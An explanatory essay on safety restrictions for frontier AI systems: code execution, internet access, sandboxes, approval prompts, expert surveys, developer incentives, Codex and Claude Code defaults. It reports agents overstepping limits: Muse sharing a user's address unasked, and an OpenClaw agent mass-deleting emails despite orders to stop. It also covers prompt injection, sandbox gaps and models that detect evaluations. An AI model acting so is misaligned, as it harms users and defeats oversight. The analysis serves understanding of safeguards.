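# Safety restrictions on frontier AI systems: which ones developers adopt, and what their incentives are

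## What safety restrictions have been recommended, and why?

A safety restriction limits what an AI system may do or access, or who may use it, in order to reduce harm. The most debated restrictions concern frontier AI systems, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the tools that come with them. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic develop these systems. Researchers inside and outside the companies have recommended limits for many years. The companies rejected some of this advice, adopted some in weaker form, and in 2026 went back to a few limits they had earlier done without.

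Such a system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that a computer has fitted to a great deal of text and that produces new text in reply to what a user types. By itself, a model only produces text. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names, the model writes the program, but a person has to run it.

Tools change this by letting the model operate ordinary software, such as a search engine or the command line programmers use to control a computer, by writing commands. Software around the model carries out each command and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The tool with the widest reach is code execution, which runs programs the model has written instead of only displaying them. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps, trying something, reading the result and trying again, and no one has to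 approve each step.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. An agent with live internet access can send requests to real websites, including requests that submit a form or upload a file. If the agent is given a stored copy of a website instead, nothing it does to the copy reaches the site's owner.

### What a restriction limits, and when

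*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents after a model's release, sorts restrictions by the type of action a company takes. A company can block or admit particular users, cap how often they call the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. These categories suit emergency response, but they separate the limits that matter for agents, with restrictions on autonomy under features and restrictions on tools and web browsing under uses. Sorting restrictions by what they limit keeps these together.

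Some restrictions limit what a model learns. A developer can leave material out of the training data or try to remove a skill afterwards, though removing it completely is hard. The usual method is further training on human feedback. *Deployment Corrections* points out in a footnote that this steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying ability.

Other restrictions limit what a model can run. The strictest allow it only to produce text. Looser ones let it run code in a sandbox, and still looser ones let it run code on a user's own computer, perhaps with a person approving each command.

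Another restriction limits which files, accounts and parts of a network a model can reach. The settings also range from no connection, through stored copies and short lists of approved sites, to live internet access.

The last kind of restriction limits who can use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone, even anonymous users, could use deliberately limited systems for education. Users of more capable systems would have to register and prove their identity, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, for vetted purposes. Under this proposal, access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, so concerns about frontier systems don't justify restricting weak ones.

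Any of these limits can apply at four stages: training, evaluation, use by employees inside the company, and finally public release. During training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and many of those tasks require running code. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, often come before release. An agent with a command line and a network connection can affect outsiders at any stage, including training, but most of the published recommendations concern released products.

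### One task under different restrictions

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a software library, which is shared code that other programs rely on. The library handles dates and gives wrong answers in leap years. Volunteers maintain it in public, and anyone can propose a change.

| Restriction | What the agent can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| No training on code | Discuss the bug report in general terms | Write a usable fix |
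| Text output only | Write a fix for a person to copy in | Find out whether the fix works |
| Code execution in a sandbox, no network | Change its own copy of the library, run the tests, try again | Fetch a missing component, or send the fix to anyone |
| Sandbox plus stored copies of approved sites | Also install components and read documentation | Change anything on an outside site |
| Live internet access, with approval for anything sent | Also read the current discussion and prepare a submission | Submit it without a person's consent |
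| Live internet access, no approval | Submit the fix itself | Nothing technical stops it from posting elsewhere too |

The big gain in usefulness comes between the second row and the third. With text output only, the user has to run each attempt and paste back each error message. Once the agent can run the tests itself, it can make twenty attempts while the user is away. It doesn't need live internet access for this if someone has already put the right components in the sandbox. Live access adds convenience and fresh information, but also nearly all the risk to strangers. A limit on who may use the agent can apply to any row of the table, since it doesn't change what the agent can do for the people allowed to use it.

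Ordinary programmers already use agents with permissions in the lower half of the table. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports a questionnaire at one software organisation in which 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review, though the question did not separate what a tool can do from what people had used it for. Some programmers set their own limits. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports interviews with one engineer who was alarmed to realise that the agent could run scripts on his own machine, and another who took away its permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Both had worked this out for themselves rather than from company guidance.

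Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have also set rules for the AI contributions they receive. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that some projects welcome AI-assisted contributions but forbid autonomous agents. The attrs project, for example, bans all "unsupervised agentic tools". At least one project dropped its ban on AI-generated changes and added instructions for agents to follow. Unlike a sandbox, a written policy works only if the agent or its user respects it.

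### Why limit code and internet access

There are two arguments for limiting code execution. First, a running program can delete or copy files, and it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks. Second, AI models are software and are trained using software, so a system that is good at programming can help build its own successor. Decades ago, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

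An agent with internet access can damage a live website and harm people who had no part in the decision to run it, whereas damage confined to a sandbox affects only the developer. An agent that can send requests can also send data with them. That data might be a customer's files or, in the worst case, the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy.

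Both arguments lead to the same design, a system that thinks freely but acts under supervision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarizes this as high capability ≠ high autonomy. It argues that a system's authority to act should depend on the needs of the application and the quality of its safeguards, and should not grow automatically as its performance improves. The paper also acknowledges the limits of this approach. Supervision requires reviewers who can judge the actions put before them. People and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions even when the model has no access to anything. Malicious users can do harm with a system that has very little autonomy, and well-meaning users can follow its bad advice.

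### Tegmark's list and the older argument about isolation

The best-known short statement of the advice dates from 25 April 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for *TIME*, listed four things not to do with powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to code, because this makes it easier for the system to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
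- Don't give it a public API (an application programming interface, the channel through which other people's programs can call on a model), because malicious actors could build it into their own code.
- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards speed over safety.

Tegmark presented the list as a summary of "conventional past wisdom" on how to avoid an intelligence explosion, and in the next sentence he accused the industry of having broken every rule on it. He cited no sources for the summary, so it is hard to say how many researchers would have agreed with all four points before 2023.

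The fourth rule concerns the conduct of companies and governments, so only the first three are restrictions on a system. Tegmark's reason for the second rule is about what a model might *learn* from the internet, while the table above is based on a somewhat different worry, about what an agent might *do* there. Replacing internet access with a stored copy of the web would address the worry about what an agent does, but not Tegmark's worry about what a model learns.

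The rule about coding comes from Good, whom Tegmark quotes at length. Tegmark's earlier book, *Life 3.0*, includes a story based on the idea. In the story, as recounted in Robin Hanson's review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a small team gives a system the single task of programming AI systems. Within five hours, it has redesigned its own software four times and become better than people at that task.

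The rule about the internet belongs to an older debate over whether people could keep a dangerous AI in a "box". *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that debate from the side of those who doubted a box would work. Around 2010, sceptics of AI risk used to say that developers would surely isolate an advanced AI, physically and digitally, and let it speak only to trained gatekeepers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, tested this in a private chat in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the guard. He bet that he could persuade the guard to let him out, and he won.

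That bet is better known, but the main argument does not depend on manipulation. Any channel that makes an AI useful is also a channel for harm. Burying an AI's computers in concrete would make it "safe, but useless". Suppose instead that the AI can talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will invent something no human could. To benefit from the invention, Alice must carry out steps she does not fully understand, which lets the AI act in the world through her.

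The argument against isolation is hard to answer for a mind far beyond human understanding, but it is much weaker for the date library. A maintainer can read a fix of a dozen lines, run the tests and reject it, so the channel there is both useful and reasonably safe. Its safety depends on whether the person receiving the work can check it, which varies with the task and the system's capability. The argument shows that no useful system can be perfectly isolated, but not that partial isolation is useless. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the old dispute as outdated because companies now routinely connect their models to the internet and let them run code.

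### What experts agreed to in 2023

On 26 April 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, opened a survey on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. GovAI used the term to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 invited experts responded. They rated their agreement with 50 statements, 30 of them compulsory, on a five-point scale. The median participant finished in 11 minutes.

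One survey statement was that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment", such as restrictions on who can use the model, how they can use it, and whether the model can access the internet. Forty-two people strongly agreed, eight somewhat agreed and one was neutral. This 98% agreement was among the highest in the survey.

Agreement was lower for more definite statements. About 80% agreed with "model containment", which means isolating models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for instance on machines with no network connection. This was the item closest to the old idea of keeping an AI in a box. About 78% of those who answered thought labs should treat internal use of a model much like external release, and the average strength of agreement with that statement was among the lowest in the survey. Only 57% wanted labs to refrain from releasing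 models much more capable than any existing one.

Whether releasing a model through an API counts as a restriction depends on the alternative. Tegmark's list treats a public API as a danger, while about three quarters of respondents in the GovAI survey agreed that labs should strongly consider releasing powerful models *only* through an API. An API gives more access than keeping the model in-house, but less than publishing the weights, after which the developer can't withdraw them.

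In *New Survey*, a summary for a wider audience, the GovAI team described support for practices including safety restrictions as "overwhelming". The numbers justify that word, but what developers would have to do depends largely on what "appropriate" means. A developer could satisfy the statement by giving its released model no internet access, or by giving every subscriber's agent live internet access and blocking a short list of sites. Respondents did not have to say which they had in mind, how much delay or lost revenue they would accept, or whether they meant now or in five years. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they acknowledge that they specified no timing and did not ask for reasons. They defend the abstract wording, arguing that broad agreement gives later, more detailed work something to build on.

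The survey's other weakness is its sample, because the organisers chose people with a record in AI safety and governance. They acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they already knew. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AI labs. An unnamed reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) raised both problems, saying that the survey had too many safety-minded respondents and that agreement in the abstract is hard to use as a guide to what anyone would implement.

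On average, lab employees agreed with the 50 statements more than academics or members of civil society did. This may be partly because the organisers had drawn some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do. Lab employees also gave the safety-restrictions statement a higher average score than the other groups. They agreed less strongly with pausing the development of a model found to have dangerous capabilities, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.9 for everyone else. Neither of these two single-statement differences was statistically significant in so small a sample, so they are at most a hint that lab employees accept vague commitments more readily than ones that would stop work.

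### Later surveys

No later survey has repeated the GovAI question exactly. The closest is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. One of these, "capability restrictions", is a close match. It covers limits on advanced autonomy, such as carrying out long tasks, and on tools, such as web browsing. Several experts thought such limits could work well against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and against disruption of critical infrastructure. They expected less effect on bias or on harm to democratic processes, which don't depend on a model being able to act.

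Some of them also doubted that companies would give up the revenue, or that anyone could remove one capability without damaging others. Some feared that restrictions would drive development underground, or that skilled programmers would get around them. The study recommends eight priority measures, and capability restrictions are not among them. Most of the eight concern scrutiny, such as outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Only one, the filtering of inputs and outputs, limits what a released system does from day to day.

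Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Participants therefore judged whether a restriction would work if a company had to adopt it, not whether a company would choose to. Uuk and colleagues also warn that rating a measure effective is not the same as endorsing it. Only about 8% of respondents came from industry, whereas the GovAI sample drew heavily on industry.

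More recent work has mostly shifted from recommending restrictions to describing risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large scientific review, makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*. But the report found that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the news agency AAP. This weakens a common argument for loosening restrictions, that the model behaved well in testing.

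*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. The survey did not cover which safeguards developers should adopt, but one of the risks was competition between developers. The experts rated competition and dangerous capabilities as the most severe risks, both at 3.49 out of 5, and gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. They also judged that developers and governments carry most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks, while users and the general public are the most exposed to them.

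## Why did developers let AI write code and use the internet?

Developers had broken the rule about coding well before Tegmark wrote it down. OpenAI opened an API to outside programmers in June 2020, and in August 2021 it released Codex, a model trained on public code to turn plain English into programs. In 2021, OpenAI researchers also built a model that could search the web, but ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had no browser until 23 March 2023. That day, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a browser, a code-execution tool called "code interpreter", and a way for other companies to connect their services.

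These first versions still followed part of the old advice. The browser could read pages but couldn't submit forms, so it couldn't post a comment. The actor George Takei therefore exaggerated when he told his newsletter's readers, in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, that ChatGPT now had as much access as anyone on the web. Plugins from companies such as Expedia and Instacart did give it a narrower way to book and order things. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this limit made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Only a small group of subscribers and developers could use these features at first.

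The next products dropped these limits. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that fills in web forms. In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which lets its model Claude work from a programmer's command line. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how work changed for the company's own staff. Until 2025 they copied snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Then agents began editing whole files, and now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

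Consumers have agents too. Meta's Muse topped Apple's app chart within days of its launch in September 2026. The New Republic recounts a case in which Muse reportedly accepted a low offer for something its user was selling, then gave the buyer the user's home address, without telling the user about either.

The public API also made the rule about the internet harder to keep, because anyone who can call a model from their own program can connect that program to a browser. OpenAI noted in its announcement that many developers were already experimenting with ideas like plugins. A month later, Tegmark pointed out that people had set GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to work on self-improving AI, in one case with the stated aim of destroying humanity. To keep GPT-4 off the internet, OpenAI would have had to close the API or police what customers did with it, in addition to not building a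 browser itself.

### The reasons developers gave, and what happened next

OpenAI gave its models tools mainly to make them more useful. A model without tools is limited to its training data, so it can't look up yesterday's news. OpenAI also presented internet access as a safety gain, because readers can check an answer that comes with links. Users wanted access too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called plugins "a heavily requested feature", The Decoder reported at the time.

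Tegmark accepted that even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could bring huge benefits if people could align its goals with their own. He objected that nobody yet had a trustworthy plan for doing so.

Users wanted some of the new features much more than others. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) relayed a remark by Altman that plugins had not yet found "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison hadn't found a third-party plugin worth keeping either, but every day he used browsing and the code interpreter, the two features that the old advice would have ruled out. He is only one user, though the later sales of coding agents suggest that his preferences were common.

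OpenAI's second reason was that it would learn from releasing the features gradually, a policy it calls iterative deployment. This reason has some merit. Before the launch, testers assigned to attack the system had found that unprotected plugins could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, and OpenAI used those findings in its design. A wider group of users would presumably find more problems.

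But a developer has to learn fast enough to act before the next release, and Tegmark complained in 2023 that AI was growing more powerful faster than anyone was learning to control it. Anthropic conceded a version of this problem in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It warned that AI's contribution to research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers an amended version of the filing, the company's data on its own pace arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. Another drawback of gradual release is that each step brings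 in customers who would lose something if the company reversed it.

OpenAI's third reason was that it could use safeguards instead of withholding these abilities. It would let the model run code only inside a good enough sandbox, and browse only to read. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that people regularly break such limits. It cites a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for connecting language models to other programs, though that count doesn't measure how much harm anyone did with them.

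NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's safeguards had failed to prevent the misuse. A model that could only produce text might still have helped the hackers write their programs, but they would have had to run every step themselves. Anthropic kept selling Claude Code. In its filing, the company acknowledges that people may get round its automated filters and monitoring, and that it may disable them by accident.

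The oldest objection to teaching AI to code was that it would speed up the development of AI, and it has. Claude now helps run experiments, produce training data and review code for the next version of Claude. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". At the start of November 2026, the company told investors that it could reach this threshold imminently. On 10 November it said it had reached it, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it already has. AI helping to build better AI, the first step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, no longer looks speculative, though it is still an open question whether an explosion will follow.

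### How much money is involved

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, partly because it is preparing to sell shares. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says its run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's run rate that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of revenue a year after its preview.

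That share is a low estimate for coding and agents together, because it leaves out businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's API. It is also dated, since the company's total run rate had passed $47 billion by late May and Claude Code's share may have risen or fallen.

Anthropic has also made spending commitments that it can pay for only if it keeps growing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts its revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and its commitments to buy computing power in the coming years at hundreds of billions. If demand for Claude Code and its other products levels off, the company could struggle to meet those commitments.

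Developers also use their own coding agents heavily. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before Claude Code's preview, and more than 80% as of May 2026. The company's leadership put the share above 90% when including scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The S-1 gives a figure of more than 90% of "contributions" for September 2026.

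Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution. The number comes from internal records that no outsider has checked. It also advertises Anthropic's product, since the filing presents that product as doing nearly all of the company's engineering.

Other companies report that AI writes a smaller share of their code. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* gives 75% for Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and between 20% and 30% for Microsoft. He warns that some companies count only new code and others count anything AI helped with, so ranking them would not mean much. The rise at Google is more informative than the gap between Google and Microsoft.

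The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would with no AI, and the company thought even that was somewhat high. The S-1 reports more than 45 times as much code per engineer in the third quarter as in 2024, which probably overstates the gain even more.

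Anthropic's use of its own computing power is stronger evidence. In April 2026, the value of the company's internal use of Claude overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic valued that use at customer prices, which may be well above the cost of providing it. Still, the company could have sold much of that computing power and chose to use it instead.

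### Removing a product and slowing it down

A developer that follows Tegmark's rule about coding has no coding product, but one that adds an approval step or cuts the sandbox off from the network has a slower product that people may still buy. For example, Willison used OpenAI's first code interpreter daily even though its programs could not reach the internet.

If a coding agent earns $2.5 billion a year, and an approval step would drive away one customer in twenty, the step costs the company $125 million a year in lost sales. Withholding the agent costs the whole $2.5 billion. Suppose the approval step also prevents 80% of the harm the agent would otherwise do, and the company counts harm to others only to the extent that it ends up paying for it. The step is then worth adding once the company expects the unrestricted agent to cost it more than about $156 million a year in lawsuits, lost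 customers and repairs. Withholding the agent becomes the better choice only when that expected cost passes about $11.9 billion. The one in twenty and the 80% are invented, but for most plausible numbers there is a wide range of expected costs in which a company will accept a partial limit and refuse a total one.

Anthropic's own records give some idea of how much productivity the company would lose by limiting Claude to text. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, while Claude could only suggest code for people to copy. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code. The models also improved over that period, so code execution can't explain the whole increase, but returning to text alone would probably undo much of it.

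As models improve, a restriction that once made little difference to a developer can come close to ruling out the product, even if its wording stays the same. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Having to approve every command is a small nuisance during a four-minute task, but during a twelve-hour task it would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

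### The prediction that nobody would connect it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that companies give AI as much access as they can because an AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more money. They say this shows that sceptics were wrong to predict that developers would keep a powerful AI confined. Companies also want their systems to have enormous effects on the world, and if one company did confine its AI, a more reckless competitor would take the lead. Smaller companies and hobbyists connect each new model to every tool they can find. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the result is far more AI activity than people can monitor.

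They are right on the facts. Someone defending the old assumption could reply that it was about superhuman machines, which ChatGPT in March 2023 was not. That reply was fair in 2023, but it has become weaker because the models have improved greatly and developers have given them more access.

Companies gave AI internet access gradually, whereas the sceptics seem to have imagined a single decision about whether to connect a dangerous system. Companies connected weak models, found customers for them, and then put a stronger model behind the same product every few months. Nobody had to decide to connect a powerful AI to the internet, because the product was already connected. Keeping a powerful model offline would have meant taking a feature away from paying customers.

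### Commercial pressure or a sincere judgment?

Much of what developers did in 2023 can be explained by a sincere belief that the risk was low. OpenAI did write of "significant new risks", and Altman had described the worst case for AI as "lights-out for all of us", but people can fear future systems and still think present ones fairly harmless. Even a year later, Anthropic's best model couldn't do much beyond a four-minute task, so giving a model a read-only browser was not unreasonable. OpenAI also held back features that would have made its product more attractive, which is hard to explain by greed alone, though fear of embarrassment would explain it too. Claude Code's billions in revenue and most of today's spending commitments came later, so they help explain why companies don't withdraw this access, but not why they first gave it.

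Tegmark wrote that he believed the companies' leaders had "the best intentions", but that a race was making it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure.

The low-risk explanation is much weaker by 2026, because developers no longer describe the risk as low. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says it expects its investments in safety techniques to keep the risks of AI-built AI manageable. Neither statement is strong evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS, and they also have obvious reasons to reassure investors.

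The companies' actions are better evidence. Coding agents gained freedom as the models behind them became more capable. If the estimated risk had been the main consideration, the agents would probably have lost some freedom unless safeguards had improved just as quickly, and Anthropic doesn't claim in its filing that safeguards are sure to keep up. Commercial pressure explains the added freedom better. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

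A third possibility is that a developer thinks the risk is high but that stopping alone would make things worse, because less careful companies would carry on. Tegmark, who was arguing for a pause, wrote that "no player can pause alone". A company that holds this view will act much like one that only wants money, at least while its rivals keep going, so nobody can tell the two apart by their sales and product launches.

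It would be more revealing if a developer gave up something that sells. Anthropic has set one limit that could eventually require this. It told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Infobae also reports that the company is considering changes to its safety framework to keep people in charge. Anthropic gives up little revenue for now, because Claude can't yet do the job alone. If Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, the limit will mean giving up a lot of revenue at about the time Claude becomes able to do it.

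## What limits do released products carry instead?

Coding agents now do most of what Tegmark advised against, and their developers place smaller limits on them. Most products combine several limits, such as a sandbox, approval prompts and stored copies of web pages. Users can turn many of these off. Some products also use a classifier, a second model that judges requests or actions and blocks some of them.

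Many of the limits guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a hidden instruction that makes a coding agent send part of the user's work to a stranger's server.

An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" (Krebs on Security, 2026). The theft requires all three. Few people would want an assistant that couldn't see their files or read anything new, so developers mostly restrict the agent's ability to send things out.

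### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI has reused the name Codex for its current coding agent. On a user's own computer, Codex starts inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026. It can read files and run commands, but it can write only in the user's working folder and temporary folders, and its commands can't use the network. It needs the user's approval to do more. Its web search uses an index of stored pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the model's exposure to instructions planted on live pages. Users can undo these limits one at a time, or remove the sandbox and approvals together with a setting nicknamed "yolo".

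Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default. Instead, sessions in the newest versions start in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions before they run, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Users can go back to approving actions by hand or choose a mode that skips nearly all checks.

The table compares the two agents on a user's own computer, with Codex as of June 2026 and Claude Code as of late November.

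| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off |
| Network access for commands | Off | Subject to the classifier; with the sandbox on, each new site needs approval |
| Who reviews riskier actions | The user, or an automated reviewer if the user chooses it | A classifier |
| What the user can switch off | The sandbox, the network limit and approvals | The classifier and nearly all prompts |
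| What an employer can enforce | The sandbox, approvals, stored-page search, files the agent may not read | The sandbox, a list of approved sites, a ban on auto mode or on skipping checks |

A sandbox and a classifier fail in different ways. A classifier can misjudge whether a command is safe. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* points out that the operating system enforces a sandbox on the running program, so the boundary holds whatever the model chose to run. But a sandbox can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it will let an agent wreck the project folder and stop it from fetching a harmless component. Claude Code users can have both protections if they turn the sandbox on.

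Even then, the sandbox covers commands but not Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. By default, sandboxed commands can still read files that hold passwords and keys. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox.

Both companies also run their agents in the cloud, on isolated machines that receive a copy of the project. Codex has internet access while it installs components, but loses it before the agent starts work. Users can turn access back on for the whole web or for listed sites, and can limit it to requests that read pages. In the earlier date library example, this limit would let the agent read the documentation but not submit its fix. The limit offers less protection against leaks, because a request to read a page can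 carry data in its address.

Cloud sessions of Claude Code start with a list of approved sites, mostly for downloading software components. Anthropic lets users extend or remove this list. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a similar list.

Anthropic restricts network access more tightly by default on its own machines than on its customers'. One likely reason is that Anthropic knows what is installed on its own machines, so restricting network access breaks less there. Another possible reason is that if a cloud agent attacked a stranger's website, the attack would come from Anthropic's computers.

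These defaults change often. OpenAI, for example, has made Codex rely less on the user's attention and more on the sandbox. In August 2026 it retired the strictest approval setting, which prompted the user before any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a guide for programmers, explains that the replacement prompts only before the agent leaves the sandbox, although teams can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. OpenAI also tightened the sandbox on Linux and Windows. If the software can't determine whether the agent may open a file, it now denies access instead of allowing it.

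### What an employer can enforce

Employers have a stronger reason than their staff to keep the limits on. A programmer who switches off approvals saves time, while the employer bears most of the loss if the agent publishes the company's code.

Companies that use Codex can set requirements that their staff can't override, such as a ban on running without a sandbox. OpenAI does this with its own employees, whose agents must stay in the sandbox, search only stored pages, and get approval before contacting an unfamiliar site.

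When these requirements are sent from OpenAI's servers, Codex applies them on a "best-effort basis", according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. If Codex has no valid saved copy and can't download a new one, it runs without them. An employer can avoid this by installing the requirements on each employee's computer.

Anthropic lets employers require the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid the mode that skips checks. But their developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and employers have no setting to stop them. Employers can also block particular commands by name, though Anthropic warns that such a rule catches the usual form of a command and isn't a security boundary. In the cloud, employers can offer staff a shared environment with a standard list of approved sites, but can't impose that list on environments staff create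 themselves.

### How often users remove the limits

Each approval prompt takes a little of the user's time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. For each of the other 720, the agent would have had to stop and wait for a person's approval. At ten seconds per approval (an invented figure), users would have spent two hours approving actions, and an automated reviewer refused only seven of the 720. The wait is often a bigger problem than the time spent approving, because an agent that needs permission at midnight can't continue until someone responds in the morning.

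Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe how people respond to approval prompts. Some switch to full access. Others write rules so broad that they allow almost anything. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file let Codex launch copies of itself with all limits off, without asking for approval. Still others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand.

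Anthropic reported similar habits among its customers in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

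Users also approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the number alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, which is more telling. People evidently object when a question seems worth their time, and they don't seem to think most permission prompts are worth it.

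The default setting therefore matters. A limit that is on by default protects everyone except users annoyed enough to remove it, rather than only those who know about it and look for it. But a default that is too strict may protect less than a looser one, because users who are tired of prompts tend to remove all the limits, not just the one that bothered them.

### OpenClaw and the demand for full access

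Users who find the commercial products too restrictive can also switch to OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security describes it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. It can then manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through chat apps, and it acts without waiting for a prompt. It therefore has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and its popularity suggests that many people want an agent with that much access.

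In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk. Her messages ordering it to stop didn't work, so she had to run to the computer to halt it.

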